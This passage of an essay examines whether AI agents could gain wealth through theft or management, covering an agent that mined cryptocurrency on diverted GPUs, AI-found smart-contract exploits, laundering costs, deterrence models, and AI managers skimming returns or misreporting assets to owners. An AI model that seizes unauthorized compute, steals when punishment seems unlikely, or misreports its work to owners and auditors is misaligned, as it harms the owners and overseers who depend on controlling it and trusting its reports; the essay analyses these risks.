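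At least one AI agent has mined cryptocurrency without anyone asking it to. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by an Alibaba-affiliated team, reports that an agent called ROME diverted some of the GPUs meant for its training to mining, which its tasks did not require. The team found out when Alibaba Cloud's firewall raised an alarm, and traced the activity to the agent. They attribute the mining to reinforcement learning, a method that rewards an agent for successful results. According to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto*, the team then tightened the agent's restrictions and changed its training.

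*Let It Flow* reports higher operating costs but gives no figure for the cryptocurrency mined. At Sysdig's ratio, $10,000 of diverted GPU time would have produced about $190 of cryptocurrency. The incident makes it more plausible that agents will take compute when they can, but it is weak evidence that an agent could support itself this way, particularly since ROME's developers had already given it access to the machines.

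### Flaws in blockchain contracts

Smart contracts can hold large sums for their users, and a flaw in the code may let a stranger withdraw the money. In research with Anthropic's Fellows program, Xiao, Killian and colleagues tested whether AI agents could find such flaws at a profit. They used simulated copies of blockchains, so nobody lost money.

In October 2025 they ran two models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws. Both models found the same number of new flaws, two. These were the results for GPT-5, the cheaper model:

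| | Total | Per flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated income | $3,694 | $1,847 |
| Cost of running the model | $3,476 | $1,738 |
| Difference | $218 | $109 |

That is a return of about 6 percent, before subtracting the cost of building the system or converting stolen currency into something the thief can spend.

While Xiao and colleagues were arranging to rescue the money exposed by the first flaw, an anonymous volunteer recovered it and returned it to its owners. Four days after the agent found the second flaw, a thief used it to take about $1,000. Anyone who tried to steal the money after that would have spent the $3,476 and received nothing.

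The money is also spread unevenly around that average. In a separate test on contracts that real attackers had already exploited, three models took a simulated $4.6 million, and two contracts accounted for 92 percent of it. A thief might therefore lose money on most searches and make it back on a rare large one. An attack's earnings depended mainly on how much money the contract held and had almost no relation to how complicated the code was. Skill still made some difference, since Claude Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million in one case where GPT-5 took $1.12 million.

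The cost of searching is also falling. Over four generations of Claude models, the tokens needed for a successful attack fell by about 70 percent. If the cost of the October search fell by a similar amount, the profit would rise from $218 to about $2,660. But rival thieves can rent the same models. *EvoPoC* (2026) tested an automated attack system with several models, and each found more than $86 million in simulated income. If a weaker model does nearly as well, the owner of the best model has little advantage.

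Developers can use these models too, and they need to check only their own contracts. The attacker had to check about 1,400 contracts for each flaw found, at an average cost of $1.22 per contract. But a single check can miss a flaw, and some developers are inattentive. Xiao and colleagues got no reply from the developer of one flawed contract and could not find a way to contact the developer of the other.

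*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (2026) argues that AI similarly reduces defenders' costs for other software by helping them understand unfamiliar code, confirm that a flaw matters and draft a repair. It adds that the price of a reliable attack won't necessarily fall to the cost of running a model, because many suspected flaws are useless to an attacker. Someone who can consistently produce working attacks might therefore keep a profit margin.

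AI may matter more for small thefts that were never worth a person's time. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) points out that mistakes cost a thief relatively little. If 10 percent of attempts fail, the thief loses about 10 percent of the income. A freelancer whose work was wrong that often would lose clients, so an agent too unreliable for honest work might still be able to steal.

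### The Binance theft

A thief who steals money doesn't need to put a machine to work, but still has to make the money spendable. In late October 2026, hackers took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. US authorities attributed the theft to a North Korean hacking group (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). Because humans carried out the theft, its size doesn't show how much an AI agent could take on its own.

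The thieves quickly lost access to much of the money. According to The Korea Times' *FBI says US has seized $1.2 bil. worth of cryptocurrency* (2026), the US government and private companies froze more than $2.7 billion, or about 43 percent of what was stolen. *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that by November 12 the Justice Department had court permission to seize or restrain $1.2 billion of the frozen money. On November 23, the department began legal proceedings to recover more than $1 billion (Casiano, *US moves to recover over $1B in crypto*, 2026).

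The other $3.6 billion is probably worth considerably less than that to the thieves. A researcher told Greig that the group usually sells what it steals to Chinese money launderers right away, for a lump sum or a percentage. ForkLog describes services that buy cryptocurrency at a discount, knowing that it comes from crime. The amount a thief can spend is

*spendable money = amount stolen × (1 − share frozen) × (1 − launderers' discount)*

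If the discount were 30 percent, the Binance thieves would end up with about $2.5 billion, or 40 cents for every dollar they took. The actual discount could be much higher or lower.

Launderers supply a complement to theft, and they can charge more when few others offer it. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) cites an estimate by the research company Chainalysis that criminals laundered more than $82 billion of cryptocurrency in 2025. Chinese-language networks handled $16.1 billion of it. Asia Times puts the 2020 total at $10 billion. Launderers keep a fraction of these sums. If the growth reflects more launderers competing for business, thieves should be paying lower fees.

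An unowned agent would be in a weaker position than the North Korean hackers because it would have no government to protect it. It would also have no court to turn to if a launderer kept everything. It could try to pay for GPUs directly with stolen cryptocurrency. But the FBI has published the Binance thieves' addresses and asked the industry to block payments from those addresses, so a supplier who accepted the money could lose it.

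Even so, one large theft could make an agent rich. At 40 cents on the dollar, stealing $10 million would leave it with $4 million, enough to rent about 50 B200s for a year at December's price. An agent that started with $10,000 and reinvested a 5 percent profit every month would need about ten years to accumulate that much.

### More thieves and the same victims

Because agents can copy themselves, a profitable kind of theft would soon attract more thieves. Ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, gives some idea of how this could affect the income from each theft. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* reports Chainalysis's finding that claimed attacks rose by 50 percent in 2025. Payments totaled about $820 million, nearly the same as the first count for 2024, so average income per claimed attack fell by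 about a third.

Crowding was one possible cause. Companies have also become better at recovering from attacks, regulators discourage payment, and police have broken up several large gangs. Only 28 percent of victims paid, the lowest share on record. The median payment rose from $12,738 to $59,565 as more gangs went after large companies, so some attackers earned more even though the average attack brought in less.

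Criminals also buy access to victims' systems from other criminals. According to The Record, the average price of this access fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026, which a cybercrime prevention company attributes to oversupply. If access bought for $439 reliably earned $1,000 a day for 20 days, buyers would bid the price up toward $20,000. The low price suggests that most of this access earns very little, or that few buyers have the skills and contacts to make money from it. An agent that sold more of this access would add to the oversupply.

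AI seems to help some criminals earn more. Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses* reports that scam operations with payment links to AI vendors took in an average of $3.2 million, compared with $719,000 for other operations. Larger operations may be more likely to buy AI tools, so the comparison doesn't measure how much the tools helped. Any extra income goes to the scammers and their AI suppliers, and will probably shrink once rival scammers use the same tools.

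### Crime revenue and spending on compute

Whether theft could make AI agents major owners depends partly on how much there is to steal. Estimates vary widely depending on what they count. The United Nations crime research institute, UNICRI (2026), cites more than $16 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2024, and a much broader estimate of $442 billion for scams worldwide in 2024–25. Burns Koven (2026), testifying to a US Senate committee, put cryptocurrency scams at about $17 billion in 2025.

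| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Ransomware payments, 2025 | about $0.8 billion |
| Losses reported to the FBI, 2024 | over $16 billion |
| Cryptocurrency scams, 2025 | about $17 billion |
| Scams worldwide, 2024–25 | about $442 billion |
| Nvidia's revenue at its latest quarterly rate | about $463 billion a year |

The categories overlap, so they can't be added together. TRM Labs' *2026 Crypto Crime Report* (2026) puts illicit cryptocurrency flows in 2025 at $158 billion, but that figure measures how much money moved, which can be much more than criminals earned.

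Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about equal to what cryptocurrency scammers took in all of 2025. An agent that captured 1 percent of that scam income would have $170 million a year, enough to rent about 2,200 B200s. Renting a million B200s would cost about $78 billion a year, more than four times what all cryptocurrency scammers took in 2025.

If the worldwide estimate is right, scammers take almost as much as Nvidia's customers spend on its products, though those customers also pay for buildings and electricity. But many separate groups share the scam income and spend part of it on their own operations. An agent would have to displace a large fraction of them to rival the biggest AI companies' spending on compute, though it could run many copies of itself with much less.

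### When is trade better than theft?

*Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) models an AI that gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc to make paperclips. Humans own the zinc. The AI can buy or steal it, and if it steals, the humans decide whether to punish it.

The AI gets *S* from an unpunished theft, gets *E* from trading, and loses *P* if the humans punish it for stealing. It prefers an unpunished theft to trading, and trading to a punished theft, so *S > E > −P*. The humans lose *H* if a theft goes unpunished and *C* if they recover the zinc and punish the AI, so they punish it only if *C* is less than *H*. The AI can work this out in advance, so it trades if *C* is less than *H* and steals otherwise.

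Suppose punishing a theft costs $100,000. The threat of punishment is credible if an AI steals $1 million from one company, but not if it takes $50 from one person. An AI that took $50 from each of 20,000 people would also end up with $1 million. Deterring it would require someone, such as a government, to pursue the thefts together. This is one reason to take seriously the small thefts that AI makes practical to automate.

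In Thompson's basic model, the humans can always catch a thief they want to punish. If they catch it only with probability *p*, stealing is worth *(1−p)S − pP* on average, so trading is better when

*p > (S − E) / (S + P)*

Suppose the hijacked machines are worth $20,000. An agent that would only break even by trading, but has $80,000 to lose if punished, is better off trading when the chance of punishment is above 20 percent. If the same agent could make $10,000 by trading, it would be better off trading when the chance is above 10 percent. An agent that would break even by trading and has nothing to lose is better off stealing unless punishment is certain.

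So the competition that keeps agents poor also makes them harder to deter, even with the legal rights that Salib and Goldstein propose. An agent might still fear being shut down, which would count as part of *P*. If an agent has an owner, a court can also make theft costly to the owner, who then has a reason to prevent it.

Punishment stops working altogether if an AI is much stronger than any government, but Thompson argues that such an AI might still not take everything. If people can move to an area that a rival AI controls, taking everything drives them away. If they can't leave, it still destroys their reason to produce. The AI then does better by taking a limited amount in each period, provided that

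*δ · (S − s) ≥ S − T*

Here *S* is what the AI gets by taking everything once, *s* is what it gets in each later period, and *T* is what it gets in every period if it limits itself instead. *δ* (delta) is how much the AI values income one period later compared with income now, from 0 (not at all) to almost 1 (nearly as much). If *S* is 100, *T* is 40 and *s* is 10, the AI limits itself when *δ* is at least two thirds.

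Thompson expects an advanced AI to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. But an AI that might lose control of its victims has reason to hurry. If each period is a month and the AI has a 5 percent daily chance of losing control, it has only a 21 percent chance of still being in control a month later. Its *δ* can't be higher than 0.21, so it takes everything now. At a daily risk of 1 percent, its chance of keeping control for the month is 74 percent, and a patient AI would limit what it takes. Partial security measures could therefore make a thief more destructive while it has access, even though they reduce what it can expect to gain.

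In the last version of the model, a powerful AI has only one chance to take anything. People respond by producing just enough for themselves, which leaves little to steal. If the AI values future zinc enough, it pays them in advance to produce more. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome only happens if humans can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is impatient.

That conclusion also depends on the AI wanting something that humans keep producing. Thompson argues that it will leave some work to humans because its computing power has better uses. But if the AI could get more from the same land, minerals and electricity by using them itself, it would gain by taking them and leaving people with nothing to produce. Even an AI that limited how much it took would still collect *T* in every period without paying for it, and so capture a large part of the returns by force.

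## Can an agent that manages assets take the return without owning them?

Unlike a thief, who loses access when the owner notices, a manager has access with the owner's permission, and the owner may never learn how much more the assets could have earned. Suppose an investor owns 100 GPUs and has an AI agent run the business. The agent chooses the customers, sets the prices, orders repairs and reports the results. All the profit legally belongs to the investor, but the agent could report five of the GPUs as broken and run its own jobs on them.

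Shareholders of large companies have a similar problem, since the people in charge often own only a percent or two of the shares. *The Invention of Corporate Governance* (Ma and Shleifer, 2025) describes four ways managers cost owners money. They may work less hard than an owner would, spend company money on comforts, expand the company for prestige, or take money, for instance by having the company overpay for supplies from a business they own.

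### Agency costs

Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, explain how a manager's share of ownership affects these losses. A manager who owns the whole company and spends $100 of its money on a thicker office carpet loses $100. If he sells 5 percent of the shares, the same carpet costs him $95, so he buys it even if it is worth $96 to him. With 1 percent of the shares he loses $1, and an AI agent with no shares loses nothing.

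Owners can pay for audits, and a manager can pay for guarantees of good behavior, but some loss usually remains. Jensen and Meckling call the total the agency cost:

*agency cost = owner's spending on monitoring + manager's spending on guarantees + remaining loss*

Suppose the GPU business would earn $1 million a year under a perfectly loyal manager, and the agent offers no guarantees.

| Spending on audits | Agent takes | Agency cost | Owner keeps |
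|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $150,000 | $150,000 | $850,000 |
| $40,000 | $60,000 | $100,000 | $900,000 |
| $80,000 | $40,000 | $120,000 | $880,000 |

The owner does best by spending $40,000 and letting the agent take $60,000. A manager can therefore keep part of the return for years, even if the owner knows roughly how much is missing.

If the investor sells the business, the buyers will expect this loss and pay less. Buyers who want a 10 percent return would pay $10 million for a business that earns $1 million a year, but only $9 million for one that earns $900,000. The seller bears the whole agency cost, and the buyers still make 10 percent. So shareholders can earn an ordinary return even when managers are taking some of the earnings.

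### Which checks work on an AI manager?

Agency costs in human companies are usually bearable. Ma and Shleifer point out that investors have mostly gotten their money back, often with a good return. Jensen and Meckling expect the losses to be small when an owner can easily measure a manager's performance and cheaply find a replacement. Owners can also sell to someone who will run the company better. In the 1980s takeover boom, 143 of the Fortune 500 companies lost their independence.

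Audits lose much of their value if the auditors are copies of the manager. If each auditor misses 20 percent of thefts and their mistakes are independent, all three of a group of three will miss the same theft only 0.8 percent of the time. Three copies of one model, given the same records, might all miss the same 20 percent. If they share the manager's goals, they might also hide what they find. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that delegation from one AI to another creates the same information gap as delegation from a human to an AI, so an owner who adds an AI auditor has to check the auditor too.

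But owners can check an AI manager in ways they can't check a human one. They can record its every action, have another developer's model audit it, or test it many times with fake opportunities to steal.

Replacing the agent with another copy of the same model won't help if the model causes the problem. Switching to a different model may be cheap, unless only the current agent knows how the business works. If switching would cost the owner $200,000 in lost sales, the agent could take nearly that much before a fully informed owner would gain by replacing it.

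Jensen and Meckling also argue that competition between companies doesn't eliminate agency costs if every company has them. If the same AI manages every GPU business and takes 6 percent of the profit from each, none is at a disadvantage. A company that found a loyal manager could charge less than the others, so competition reduces these costs only if such managers exist.

Competition among managers for the job could limit how much of the return an agent keeps. Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson wrote in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI* that AI agents could earn more than they cost because nobody can monitor them perfectly. Wei Dai asked in a comment why rivals wouldn't compete away the extra by accepting lower pay, and one of the two writers replied that this would take nearly perfect competition.

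An agent's lack of money could also prevent the bidding. If a job lets a human manager take $60,000, candidates might accept a salary $60,000 lower. But an AI manager with no salary can't take a pay cut, and without money it can't pay the owner for the job.

Legal penalties are another check on human managers. According to Ma and Shleifer, Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means, who studied large US corporations in 1932, relied on the law to stop managers from taking money. A small shareholding may deter a manager from wasting a dollar on something he values at a few cents, but it is less likely to deter him from pocketing the dollar, because he then gets its full value. A court can't imprison an AI agent, and it can fine the agent only if the agent has money.

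Training is the main substitute. If it produces an agent that doesn't want the money, the owner has little reason to fear theft. But Hadfield and Koh compare the goals developers give an AI to a contract that can't cover every situation, which makes it hard to be sure what the AI is pursuing.

### Do smarter agents take more?

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt 2026) applies the economics and law of human agents to AI. Robin Hanson argues in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that the economics gives little reason to expect a disaster. If AI managers double what a business earns, they may take twice as much, but the owner still gains. Economists usually assume in their models that agents reason perfectly, and typically find modest losses. Hanson imagines a twelve-year-old king choosing advisers and doubts that the king would do worse with smarter ones.

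Hanson also lists conditions that make agents harder to control, including when their actions are hidden, when they are hard to replace, and when they can easily coordinate. A business run and audited by copies of one model could meet all three.

Carlier and Davidson answer that modest losses could shift wealth to AI agents over time. Suppose AI managers take 6 percent of the income from the capital they run, as in the middle row of the table, and capital earns 5 percent a year. If the owners spend all their income and the managers reinvest all of theirs, the managers will be as rich as the owners after about 59 years. If the owners also reinvest everything, it takes about 240 years, ignoring the cost of audits. Both figures assume that the managers can keep what they take, which is doubtful while they have no property rights.

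### Machines that make more machines

An owner could also lose the return to software that doesn't pursue money. Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, model an economy in which machines use electricity to produce either consumption goods for people or more machines. The electricity supply is fixed, and each machine lasts for one round of production. People own the firms and the electricity, and firms decide how much electricity each machine gets. But the software on each machine determines how much of the machine's output is consumption goods and how much is new machines, and it copies itself onto every new machine.

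Ely and Szentes describe each version of the software by a number, *h*. A machine uses its first *h* units of output to make machines and the rest to make consumption goods. The best version has *h* = 1, so each machine replaces itself and makes consumption goods with the rest.

Their results cover many production functions. For example, suppose there are 100 units of electricity, and a machine that gets *e* units produces 4*e*/(1 + *e*) units of output.

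| Machines | Output per machine | Total output | Used to replace machines | Left for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.67 | 133 | 50 | 83 |
| 100 | 2 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 1.33 | 267 | 200 | 67 |
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 300 | 0 |

People do best with 100 machines. If a copying error gives one machine an *h* of 1.1, it produces 1.1 machines and only 0.9 units of consumption goods. If firms give its copies the same electricity as other machines, that one faulty machine becomes about ten after 24 rounds, while the normal machines only replace themselves.

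### Why transparency matters

If buyers can see exactly which software a machine has, prices can stop faulty machines from spreading. Suppose consumption goods, normal machines and electricity each cost $1 a unit, and nobody will pay for a faulty machine. A firm with a normal machine spends $2 on the machine and its electricity, and earns $2 from one unit of goods and one new machine. A firm that gets a faulty machine for free would still pay $1 for electricity to run it, but would sell only 90 cents' worth of goods. It would lose 10 cents, so it leaves the machine off. Ely and Szentes prove that prices of this kind can keep the efficient economy stable.

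If buyers can't tell the machines apart at all, every machine has the same price and gets the same electricity. The faulty machines multiply, and the only stable outcome is the one in the last row of the table, where machines make only more machines.

Ely and Szentes find the same result when buyers have very good but imperfect information. In this version, a buyer sees an estimate of how many machines the seller's machine produced. If the estimate is too high to be a normal machine with a measurement error, the buyer knows that the software is faulty. Even if buyers then destroy all the machines it made, its number is multiplied each round by

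*h · G(1 + a − h)*

Here *a* is the largest possible measurement error, and *G* gives the probability that the error is small enough for the faulty machine to pass as normal. The table assumes errors of up to 10 percent, with small errors more common than large ones.

| Extra machines it makes | Chance that buyers notice | Change in its number each round |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.125% | +0.4% |
| 1% | 0.5% | +0.5% |
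| 2% | 2% | about 0 |
| 5% | 12.5% | −8% |
| 10% | 50% | −45% |

Buyers eliminate the machines with large faults, but those with the smallest faults still spread because, as a fault shrinks, the chance of detecting it falls faster than the copying advantage it gives. Better measurement only makes the surviving faults smaller, so Ely and Szentes conclude that anything short of perfect transparency eventually reduces human consumption to zero.

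Their proof doesn't show how long this takes. In the example, machines that make 1 percent extra double in number about every 140 rounds. If the measurements were ten times as accurate, the fastest-growing fault would double only about every 14,000 rounds. If a round took a year, people would have a long time to find another solution. The machines would spread faster if buyers destroyed only some of those they caught.

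### What the result depends on

The most important assumption is that machines pass on their own software and people can't change it. If a company instead installs software from a checked original, a faulty machine can't pass on its error. Ely and Szentes suggest that using AI to train other AI is a present-day version of their machines, where an error could pass from one model to the next.

The final outcome also requires that nobody can build a trustworthy machine. When machines make only machines, electricity is free, because it produces nothing that people want. Anyone who knew they had a machine with *h* = 1 could use the free electricity to make consumption goods and sell them at a profit.

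The pattern of measurement errors matters too. Ely and Szentes assume that the likelihood of an error falls smoothly to zero as errors approach the maximum. If all errors up to 10 percent were equally likely and a machine made 1 percent extra, buyers would notice about 5 percent of the time. If they destroyed everything the machine made whenever they noticed, the number of such machines would fall by about 4 percent each round.

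Under the original assumptions, the result contradicts the view that owners keep the income by default. People own every firm and all the electricity throughout, but they end up with no income because their assets no longer produce anything they can consume. The machines don't get rich either, since they own nothing. Davidson's argument that poor AI agents can't influence what the economy produces fails here because the software makes that choice without needing savings.

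### The English landed aristocracy

David Duvenaud also challenges the view that owners keep the income. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025 that English aristocrats owned the land but missed most of the new industrial wealth, and that, as far as he understood, they even became a little poorer in absolute terms. He fears that people who own an AI economy without understanding it could miss out too. As a present-day example, he noted that ordinary investors couldn't directly buy shares in Anthropic or xAI, because both were private at the time.

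Duvenaud admitted that he didn't have a "slam-dunk story" for why humans wouldn't keep collecting some small rent forever. He worries that humans who neither produced anything nor made the decisions would be vulnerable, because others might stop respecting their property rights.

*Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, an essay by Beren, gives two reasons why landowners lost ground. The new wealth came from factories, railways and other assets that hardly existed before. Landowners also couldn't tell how much their land was worth to a factory owner. Suppose a field rents to farmers for £100 a year, but a factory on it could make £1,000. If landowners compete for tenants, the factory owner pays about £100 and keeps the other £900.

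Owners of compute could lose income in the same way. If a GPU rents for $8.92 an hour and a customer knows how to earn $20 with it, the customer keeps $11.08. An AI manager that found the $20 job could tell the owner it had rented the machine at the market price, and keep the difference.

Beren calculates that if newcomers capture 1 percent of the wealth each time the economy's capital turns over, the original owners' share falls by half after 69 turnovers, or after just one if newcomers capture 50 percent. The calculation assumes that the original owners never win back any of the wealth by investing in the newcomers' businesses or taxing them.

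Several commenters on Beren's essay disputed the history. One wrote that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Another argued that some aristocrats became industrialists and profited greatly. A third objected that looking at today's nobles leaves out the families that lost their wealth. Someone asked how many aristocrats prospered and how many didn't. Those figures would be much better evidence than individual examples.

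Both sides could be partly right, because a group can get richer while its share of the economy shrinks. If landowners start with 50 percent of all income, and their income doubles while the whole economy grows 20-fold, their share falls to 5 percent. Beren expects something similar for humans, who might live much better than today but own a rapidly shrinking part of the economy.

If Duvenaud's reading is correct, owning most of the world's GPUs is not enough to secure the gains from AI. The next source of wealth might be something else, and owners who kept their GPUs would collect only the market rent. If the landowners who invested in industry were typical, compute owners can protect themselves by selling or borrowing against some of their GPUs to buy the new assets early. They would need to recognize those assets and be allowed to buy them. They might depend on their AI managers for advice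 on both.

The English case is weaker evidence that managers will take the return from owners, because the industrialists got rich from factories they legally owned, and an AI manager currently can't own anything. The case is closer to a shift of wealth from the people who own compute to other people who own whatever becomes valuable next.

Another commenter on Beren's essay argued that the comparison with aristocrats would favor today's owners if developers solved alignment. Today's owners would then be like aristocrats who had 80 percent of the capital and also had 80 percent of the industrialists and workers dedicated to making them richer. Those aristocrats could have moved into factories without understanding them, because their managers would have handled the move.
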